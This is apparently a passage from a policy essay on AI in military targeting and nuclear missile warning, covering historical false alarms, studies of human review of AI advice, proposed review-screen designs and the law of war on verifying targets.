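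Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have had some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. They can rarely make a similar comparison for air strikes, because outsiders usually don't know which strikes used AI or how many civilians they killed.

The war in Iran will not provide a clean comparison either. According to Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, so there is no large group of strikes without it. Comparing the campaign with an earlier war would mix the effects of the software with those of the terrain, the rules of engagement and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams. Airwars found that far more sites were hit in the first days of the war than in any recent US or Israeli campaign, but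 cautioned that the number of targets alone cannot predict the rate of civilian harm.

On the present evidence, AI probably increases total civilian harm when a force uses it to strike many more targets under the same or looser rules. Nobody has shown whether it raises or lowers the harm per strike. The Pentagon could help answer that question because it already reviews alleged civilian harm for Congress. In its latest report, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If the military also recorded for every strike whether AI had nominated the target, and how old the newest independent evidence was, researchers could compare strikes made under the same rules in the same months.

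## Nuclear warning and the rule of two independent sensors

Central Command had days to prepare its first target list for Iran, but a US president warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have minutes to decide whether to launch. The president could not call back missiles launched by mistake. An intercontinental attack may leave only 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and one from a submarine much less, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). Officers need some of that time to check the warning and reach the president. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, put the time left for the decision at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

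There has never been a nuclear missile attack, but warning crews have had many false alarms. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a series of these in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Their figures add up to 3,850 formal conferences on warning data in 18 months, or about seven a day. Most were routine. In 147 cases the crews had detected something that might have threatened North America, but none was an attack.

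Every alarm so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the evidence would have been right each time. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The War on the Rocks article *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that operators need training for an actual surprise.

### How a warning reaches the president

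Infrared satellites usually detect a launch first, from the heat of the burning rocket motor. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, then judges whether North America is under attack.

Meanwhile, officers at several command posts discuss the data in a series of conference calls. In 1980 the first call involved duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second call brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. According to Hays, the sequence is much the same today. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, choosing from prepared options and proving his identity with codes on a card.

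As in targeting, the extra people on each call add little protection if they all rely on the same faulty data.

### Why the sensors must differ

The main protection against a faulty sensor is dual phenomenology, the practice of seeking confirmation from sensors that measure different physical effects. Sunlight can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but it does not give a radar echo. A radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the Moon for a missile attack in 1960, and another radar mistook a falling rocket body for a launch in October 1979, but neither object was giving off the heat of a missile taking off.

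Two sensors of the same kind give less protection than two of different kinds. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026), of the Nautilus Institute, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command manual. The manual gives satellite coverage of an area the top rating only if two infrared satellites view the area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile, but both satellites measure heat, so they may make similar mistakes.

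Published accounts differ on which steps the rule applies to. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the United States issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes two sources as a condition for a retaliatory launch. Hays suggests that the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines although no sensor had detected anything. The rule probably protects the final decision to launch better than the steps before it.

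Commanders do not always think it is worth waiting for a second sensor. For shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, the 2011 manual prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports. Those warnings and warnings of an attack on the United States rely on some of the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault there could affect both.

A second sensor may also be missing. The United States has closed two radars that faced south, and Hays reports concern about the resulting gap. Russia does not reliably have both kinds of confirmation, according to Washington Monthly, which cites Theodore Postol of MIT on the weakness of Russian satellites. China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's missiles land, so it faces the same problem of false alarms.

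### 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to a National Security Archive posting. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be reproduced.

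The same picture appeared at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

The three headquarters agreed because they all got their data from the NORAD computer. Officers exposed the error by checking the sensors. The radar sites reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and the satellite data did not show one either. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Another Union of Concerned Scientists account gives six minutes instead of eight.

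According to Gates's memoir, one such alarm nearly reached President Carter. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report a launch of 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and accounts differ on whether the calls came during the 1979 alarm or the one in June 1980.

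According to a White House summary in the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown concluded that the system had been vindicated because people had contained the error. NORAD built a separate software-testing site to keep simulated attacks off the live computers.

### 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

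Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Strategic Air Command's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

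Within minutes the officers had concluded that the data was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent data straight to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. The false missiles appeared only in the data from NORAD.

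NORAD itself could not see the messages it was sending to the other command posts. A second false alarm occurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the routine ones. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. It now told the officer to first compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors, under most conditions.

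The senators thought the United States had not come close to nuclear war, but they wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less confident in the safeguards and argued that commanders might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

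One such test took place in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from submarines in a training exercise. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officials ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had landed in Soviet territory, as Odom (1980) reported in the memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. A second sensor can confirm that a missile is real, but determining where it is going may take longer.

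### 1983: Petrov and the satellite

The 1979 and 1980 errors arose in computers that handled the data after the sensors had collected it. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a sensor. New warning satellites reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the computer rated the warning at its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

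Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision: five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The radars could not have detected missiles that early in their flight, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, but it became much stronger as the minutes passed and nothing appeared. Petrov also admitted that he had not been certain.

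There is less public evidence about the Petrov incident than about the American alarms, which are documented in memos and a Senate report. Most of it comes from what Petrov and his former commander, Yury Votintsev, said in the 1990s and later. They agree that the satellite system raised a false alarm and that Petrov judged it correctly.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and others would have had to act on his report. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems. That is plausible, but it describes how the procedure should have worked. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. If Petrov had reported an attack,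 Soviet leaders would have had to decide within minutes whether to wait for the radars, and nobody knows what they would have done.

### How AI could weaken the rule

AI could undermine these checks even if it had no role in launching weapons. Suppose a model combines the infrared and radar data and gives officers one number, the probability of an attack. The satellites and radars would still be independent, but a fault in the model could make them appear to agree. The officers in 1980 recognised that year's fault because they could bypass the shared computer.

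The model could also use one sensor's report to interpret the other's data. In an invented example, satellites raise 80 false alarms a year and a radar wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of them, so the two are wrong together about once in 125 years. If the software instead accepts fainter radar echoes as missiles whenever a satellite reports a launch, the radar might wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. The two would then be wrong together about every 15 months, and the screen would still show them as two sensors in agreement.

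Hays expects future systems to use AI to divide tracking among sensors and to improve how one sensor directs another to a target. This could help the systems find real missiles sooner. Hays also writes that the software must preserve corroboration from independent sensors, which would be difficult if nobody could see what each sensor had reported before the reports were merged.

Training data is another problem, because developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack and would have to rely on missile tests and simulations. A model trained on simulated attacks might well have classified the 1979 test data as a real attack with high confidence.

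Summaries could hide the disagreement that reveals an error. In 1980 the command posts were receiving different numbers, which was a strong sign of a fault. Software that gave every headquarters one consistent picture might have removed this clue.

AI could also affect the decision before any alarm. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that systems outside the nuclear network, including Maven and language models, can shape what leaders believe about a crisis. The leaders may not know that AI was involved. An enemy could also use faked recordings or tailored disinformation to influence them.

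How likely an attack seems after an alarm depends heavily on how likely leaders thought it was beforehand. Suppose the warning data is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm. If leaders had thought the chance of an attack that night was one in a million, the alarm would raise it to only about 0.1%. If they had thought it was one in 100 because of AI-assisted intelligence, the same alarm would raise it to 91%. Officers doubted the 1979 alarm partly because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

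It is hard to know how much of this has already happened. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the US is already integrating advanced AI into its nuclear command. Much of their evidence is officials' statements about future plans and AI companies' work with nuclear laboratories, neither of which shows that AI is handling warnings. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain.

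### The case for AI in warning

Warning crews have more to sort through than they did in 1980. Hayes cites six to 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift at a US warning base, compared with hundreds a day in some recent wars. Software does not get tired or bored, and it may be better than a person at telling a missile from space debris or a solar reflection. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile paths in cluttered data.

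Faster sorting could give officers more time to call a radar site or consult a colleague. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. But as in targeting, a command could use the saved time to act sooner.

AI could also make the checks more independent. An AI system could compare every message NORAD sends with the original sensor data and raise an alarm if they differ. This would probably have caught the 1980 fault at once. An ordinary program could do the same, and NORAD added something similar soon after the incident.

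Software that rejects false signals is useful only if it does not also reject real ones. Developers can measure how often it dismisses reflections and debris, but they can only use tests and simulations to estimate how often it would miss an attack. An enemy could also design an attack to look like something the software usually ignores. These are good reasons to have AI flag possible faults while officers still see the original data.

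### What states have agreed

In the best-known commitment, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like most such commitments, their agreement is not legally binding.

| Commitment | Legal force | Does it cover warning and other information systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | None | Yes. It promises human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but does not mention AI |
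| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | None | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for 2025 | A statement of policy in law | Not expressly. It concerns weapons, the validation of orders and human action in carrying them out |
| US Strategic Command's statement to Congress, 2025 | None | Yes. It promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision |
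| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | None | Yes. Its subject is command, control and communication systems, not just launch |

Section 1638 says that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The examples in the passage Hays quotes mostly concern the path from the president to the weapons, whereas a false warning travels from the sensors to the president.

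The word "informing" therefore matters, but governments have not used it consistently. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI promised human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

In January 2026, Hays wrote that the US government had made no explicit decision to put AI into the parts of the system where people make critical nuclear decisions. Strategic Command was already exploring how AI could speed up human decisions.

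Even the broader promises may not protect the two-sensor rule, because an officer who watches a single AI-made estimate and passes it to the president still counts as a human in the loop. To preserve the rule, a government would also have to promise that the officer can see what the satellites and the radars each detected before any software combines the data.

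## Designs that keep human checks independent

The crews who dismissed the false missile warning of June 1980 could look at the sensors without going through the computer that had failed. People who review target nominations likewise need a way to see the evidence without going through the software. Researchers have proposed several designs for this, but almost all the experiments on them took place outside the military, mainly with doctors and online volunteers. The results can suggest which designs are worth trying in a headquarters, but not how well they would work there.

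### Judging before the advice appears

The simplest design hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who searched X-rays for 33 kinds of abnormality. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before revealing the flags, and could then change their answers.

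When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. On the abnormalities with the most dependable answer key, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few participants, differences this small could be due to chance. Judging first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

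The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate overall. The design kept their judgement independent but wasted much of the AI's help. A command could avoid this by sending each disagreement to a third person instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider.

People do not always stick to their own judgement after seeing an AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that experts whose first assessment differed from the AI's moved about halfway towards it on average, and that time pressure strengthened the effect.

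The order mattered less in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. Giving an opinion first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding doctors who did not follow the instructions. The AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial is better evidence about using good advice than about catching bad advice.

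The trial also found that the AI's answers were not independent of the doctors'. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it had not. For the second opinion to be independent, the software has to withhold the reviewer's answer from the model until the model has finished.

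Recording a person's first judgement also makes it possible to measure how much they rely on the AI. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if the two agreed from the start. If they disagreed, the record shows whether the person gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

None of this works if the evidence already contains the advice, as a map does when it has "missile storage" printed on the building.

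### Dates, origins and disagreements

A review screen could label each fact with its source and the date somebody last observed it. In the Minab case, the date for the school's classification would presumably have been before the school's walls were built. Nobody seems to have tested such labels in targeting, so the argument for them relies on past strikes.

The date has to be the date of the observation, because otherwise an analyst who rereads a folder and confirms it will make ten-year-old evidence look new. Also, if 600 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are more than five years old, reviewers will soon stop noticing the warning colour. An age limit that blocks approval until somebody takes a fresh look would probably work better than a label that a tired reviewer has to notice.

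If the system has recorded where each report came from, showing this would reveal reports copied from a single source, but not links that nobody has recorded.

The screen could also show conflicting claims side by side instead of merging them into one score. Everett and colleagues' system similarly listed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed. The trial did not compare this with a version without the list, so it cannot show whether the list helped. In 10% of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI left the list out. Ordinary software can compare two records every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

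Showing too many conflicts would be as useless as showing too many old dates. Sources often disagree by a few metres about where a building is, but a reviewer mostly needs to know when they disagree about what it is or who is inside. The screen can only show conflicts between sources it has access to. The analyst's 2019 remarks about the Minab site were in an unconnected system, so the screen would have shown full agreement.

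### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Nine in ten of the nominations that a calibrated system scores at 90% are sound. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which showing people the model's confidence helped them trust the model to the right degree.

A confidence score can be calibrated on average and still mislead. A model calibrated on test images, half of them military, will give scores that are far too high in a town where almost everything is civilian. The score may also measure something narrower than the reviewer thinks. For example, a model can give a 95% score for a building matching its database entry even when the entry is wrong.

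In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), confidence scores did not help people avoid a simulated AI's mistakes. The study asked 199 online volunteers to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, 49% of people working without it found the right ingredient, compared with only 8% of those who saw its advice with an explanation. Some people in the second group also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, but they did no better than the rest of that group.

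Explanations seem to help only when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A paragraph explaining why a building's loading doors suggest a missile store takes about as long to assess as the building itself, whereas a link to last week's photograph takes a few seconds to open and might show evidence against the advice, such as an ambulance.

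The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced by Schneier on Security, reports that explanations made Israeli military personnel less averse to the AI and more thoughtful about its recommendations. It does not say whether they got better at telling good nominations from bad ones. If they approved more of both, the explanations would have made the system more accepted but no safer.

### Forced pauses and questions

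A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they can simply accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* tested three. Some volunteers had to click to see the AI's advice, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, 27% of people with one of these designs found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those given explanations alone and 49% of those without AI. The experiment did not establish that any of the three designs was better than the others.

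Across all the questions, people with forcing scored 57% and those with explanations alone scored 56%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people scored about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. So forcing raised scores by about 19 points when the advice was wrong and perhaps lowered them by five when it was right, though the five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If a system were wrong only once in 100 times, forcing would reduce the total number of right answers. It would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice were at least 26 times as bad as rejecting good advice, which is probably true when the wrong advice is to strike a clinic.

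*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of who might become violent. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results in medicine more broadly. A memory-aid checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one set of cases, but training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in a different set.

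People often dislike the designs that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier findings that users found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A command that chooses its review software by asking users what they prefer may therefore end up with a less effective design.

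Reminders to pay attention are an even weaker safeguard. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, regulators opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

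The review form should require as much effort to approve a target as to refuse it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that when only one answer requires a justification, people may drift towards the answer that saves them work. Reviewers who must write a paragraph to refuse a target but can approve it with a click have a reason to approve.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints and decision logs for military AI, partly because AI removes delays that used to make commanders stop and reflect. The paper does not test the idea. Holbrook's participants usually followed random advice even with unlimited time, so a checkpoint should probably also give officers new evidence.

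### Planted false cases

Airport security uses software to test whether screeners are checking. The software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the weapon was not real.

A command could do the same with target nominations. Suppose one in 1,000 real nominations is wrong and staff add 20 false ones to each 1,000. Reviewers would then see 21 wrong nominations instead of one, with 2% more work. They would also learn immediately whether they had caught each planted case, whereas they seldom find out about real ones. In the Wharton chatbot experiment, immediate feedback and a small payment roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected.

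From the results, the command could estimate the share of wrong targets its reviewers catch, a figure that armed forces rarely publish. At 20 planted cases a day, it would have 400 after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. For a single reviewer who had seen 20 cases, it would be about 18 points, too wide to judge individuals fairly.

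The figure applies only to the kinds of error that staff plant. Reviewers who catch every mislabelled truck, for example, may still miss every outdated record. The most useful case to plant would probably be a real building whose use has changed, shown with its old entry, because a reviewer could catch the error only by checking information outside the folder.

False data in a live system is dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on its warning screens. Staff could reduce the risk by showing planted cases only on the reviewer's screen and never writing them to the target list.

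### A team or model told to object

Some organisations assign people to look for evidence against a plan. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did something close to this before the cuts. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target played this role by chance, and had outside knowledge but no power to stop the strike. Someone officially assigned to the role needs both outside knowledge and the power to stop a strike.

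A language model could easily search thousands of documents for objections to each target. But it may make some of the same errors as the model that nominated the target, and a model told to object will object to sound targets too. Suppose it objects to 45 of 50 wrong nominations and 285 of 950 sound ones. About 86% of its objections would be mistaken, and reviewers might soon learn to dismiss them. It would help to require each objection to cite a document or image that a person can check in a minute.

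The tools that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike do something similar. A source told Bloomberg that they check for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS News that the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Sankar also said that Bloomberg's reporting on Maven's role was wrong and that human error was the likely cause of the strike.

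Neither account gives an error rate or identifies the data the tools search. The choice of data matters more than who wrote the software. A checker that read only the main targeting database would have found the Minab site listed as a military facility, as the reviewers did. One that could also read the 2019 remarks or compare satellite images might have caught the error, even running inside Maven. Sankar's wording could mean that the AI now checks work the government is responsible for, such as keeping records current, but it does not establish that the AI uses evidence from outside those records.

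To see how much the data matters, suppose that 40 of 50 wrong nominations come from outdated records and ten from misread evidence. An excellent checker that uses the same database would catch nine of the ten misreadings but none of the 40 errors from outdated records. A simple search of a public map would catch 20 of those 40 errors and none of the misreadings. A command that used both would find 29 errors.

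A checker built into the command-and-control system it monitors is partly independent at best. It can catch mistakes in reasoning, but it shares any gaps in the system's data and stops working when the system does. The company that sells the checker also has a conflict of interest if it is the main source of information about how well the checker works. An outside tester could measure the checker's performance by planting false cases.

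The tools may also lead reviewers to check less, now that Maven has a feature that some Central Command staff reportedly thought it already had. This need not make things worse overall. If reviewers used to catch half of the wrong nominations and the tool catches 60%, the command catches more of them even if the reviewers stop looking. But the reviewers were the only check on errors that the tool cannot detect.

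### Sending doubtful cases to slower review

If staff relied on the software's own confidence to identify doubtful nominations, they would miss many outdated records. They could instead use triggers that do not depend on that confidence, sending a case to slower review when the newest independent evidence is too old, when the reviewer's first judgement contradicts the nomination, or when an objector finds a conflicting document.

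Suppose these triggers select 150 of 1,000 nominations, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones. Slow review would then cover 15% of the cases and 70% of the errors. The other 15 errors would go through ordinary review, where people may be less careful because they assume the doubtful cases have gone to slow review. Planting some false cases among the unselected nominations would show whether that was happening.

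### A redesigned review screen

These parts could fit together as follows for planned targets. The times are invented for illustration, and the design as a whole is untested.

| Step | What happens | Time per nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled look | A reviewer sees a recent, dated image of the building and its street, with no name, category or AI ranking, and records what the building seems to be for | 2 minutes |
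| Outside check | A second reviewer, who has not seen the folder, looks up the location in sources that do not draw on the target database | 5 minutes |
| Full folder | The first reviewer sees each fact with its date and origin, then any conflicts, and last the AI's recommendation | 3 minutes |
| Slow review, for about 150 in 1,000 | A third person who has not handled the case obtains new evidence | 60 minutes |

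In the first step, "cannot tell" has to be an acceptable answer, because many warehouses look alike from above. Some of the images should show buildings that nobody has nominated. Otherwise the reviewer will know that the system has nominated every building on the screen as a target.

For the outside check, a reviewer would consult a public map, compare old and new satellite images, and search local business listings, which Albergotti notes would have turned up the Minab school. The reviewer should search a stored copy of these public sources, since live searches for a list of coordinates could tip off the enemy. An enemy could put a fake school on a public map, so a match should lead to slow review rather than automatic rejection of the target.

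The software would block approval in any of four situations:

- the first reviewer thought the building was civilian
- the outside check found signs of a school, clinic or home
- two sources disagreed about what the building was
- nobody had independently observed its use in the past 30 days

Only the slow reviewer could lift the block, and doing so would require naming the new evidence. A commander could still overrule the block, but would have to sign a written reason that stays in the log.

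If the warehouse has become a clinic, the first reviewer might notice ambulances or answer "cannot tell". The second reviewer would probably find the clinic on the map, and the software would block approval. The slow reviewer could request a drone flight and, if it confirmed the clinic, correct the database so that the old entry did not lead to another nomination. The strike could still go ahead if no map showed the clinic, the building looked like a warehouse, and a recent report mistakenly called it one.

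For 1,000 nominations, the three ordinary steps would take about 167 hours and the slow reviews 150. Twenty planted cases and 100 images of ordinary buildings would add about seven hours. The total is 324 hours, or one ten-hour day for 33 people. At 5,000 nominations a day, the command would need 162 reviewers or would have to nominate fewer targets. Slow review would also delay some strikes by days, because a drone flight or an answer from another agency takes longer than the hour of review work.

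Sankar told CBS that AI lets one person do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, which is roughly 4,000 hours of work. He did not say how many targets that work covered, but if it was about 1,000, the redesign would use about 8% of the time saved.

Troops under fire cannot wait for this process, so a command might only have someone check live video without labels, and record that it skipped the other steps. Staff in a hurry would then be tempted to call ordinary targets urgent, so the command should also count how often they do.

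## What law, policy and military doctrine require

No law requires a force to review targets in this way, but the law of war does require attackers to check what they are attacking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty most fully. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians when choosing weapons and methods.

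When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. Staff with a month to plan a strike therefore have to check more than a platoon under fire has to.

The United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions but never ratified it. It does not accept all of Article 57 as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty, but it accepts much of the article's substance. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that the government supported the principle of taking "all practicable precautions" to minimise harm to civilians. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions, and a 2023 update added that commanders must presume people and objects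 to be protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

That presumption would probably not have saved the school in Minab. The outdated database entry was itself information indicating a military objective.

### Checking one picture against itself

Article 57 does not specify how many sources planners must consult, or whether they must be independent. Commanders can't look at everything themselves, so they have to rely on staff and equipment. If a shared display combines last night's drone video with an intercepted phone call, reading it carefully may well be enough to verify a target. But a lawyer who compares a target folder with a no-strike list from the same database learns only that two copies match, which is not verification in any ordinary sense, even if many people repeat the check.

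Whether it is also unlawful depends on what else the planners could have done. Britain's 1998 declaration describes commanders as deciding on information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them". The Minab school was on a public map, and looking it up would have taken minutes. Such a check is hard to call impracticable when staff had entered the target into Maven before the war.

The United States chose when to start the campaign and had already cut the staff who looked for civilians, which weakens any defense that the planners had 1,000 targets and only a few days. If a force could excuse itself by citing a shortage of time it created, it would have little reason to keep any reviewers. But surprise is a real military consideration, and the law doesn't require a force to give it up to spend another month checking. A sensible middle position is that a deadline can excuse skipping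 a slow check, such as a drone flight, but not one that eight people could have finished in a day.

The best-known precedent favours the planners. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but should have some discretion over which resources to use. It recommended against a criminal investigation because the aircrew had received the wrong target and another agency had given their senior leaders wrong information.

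The committee also reasoned that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. But at 400 strikes a day, precautions that work 99% of the time would still allow four strikes on wrong targets. The committee was considering charges against individuals, and a state can break the law of war even if no individual has committed a crime.

Shared software could make it even harder to hold anyone responsible, because everyone in the process can blame the system for the error. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch worries that states will gradually accept a model's probabilities in place of a legal assessment, and that the protection of civilians will weaken without any treaty changing. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, also focuses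 on the risks but accepts that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap

The main US policy on human control of AI in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

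Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It does, however, define semi-autonomous weapons to include those that find possible targets, point them out to their operators and rank them. Oddly, the directive therefore covers a missile launcher that ranks targets on its own screen but not a headquarters program that ranks targets for a hundred launchers.

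The gap is limited because every strike must still comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever software the planners used, and other Pentagon rules on testing and security still apply to the software. But Maven is not subject to the directive's specific requirement that designers and senior officials consider human judgement before anyone relies on the system. Outsiders know little about how well such systems perform, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticises forces for deploying them without transparent testing.

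### Faster targeting, fewer civilian-harm staff

Pentagon strategy has encouraged faster targeting under both recent administrations. The 2023 AI strategy named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and the 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Such redesigns can make work faster, but they also tend to remove the older steps that staff would need if the software failed.

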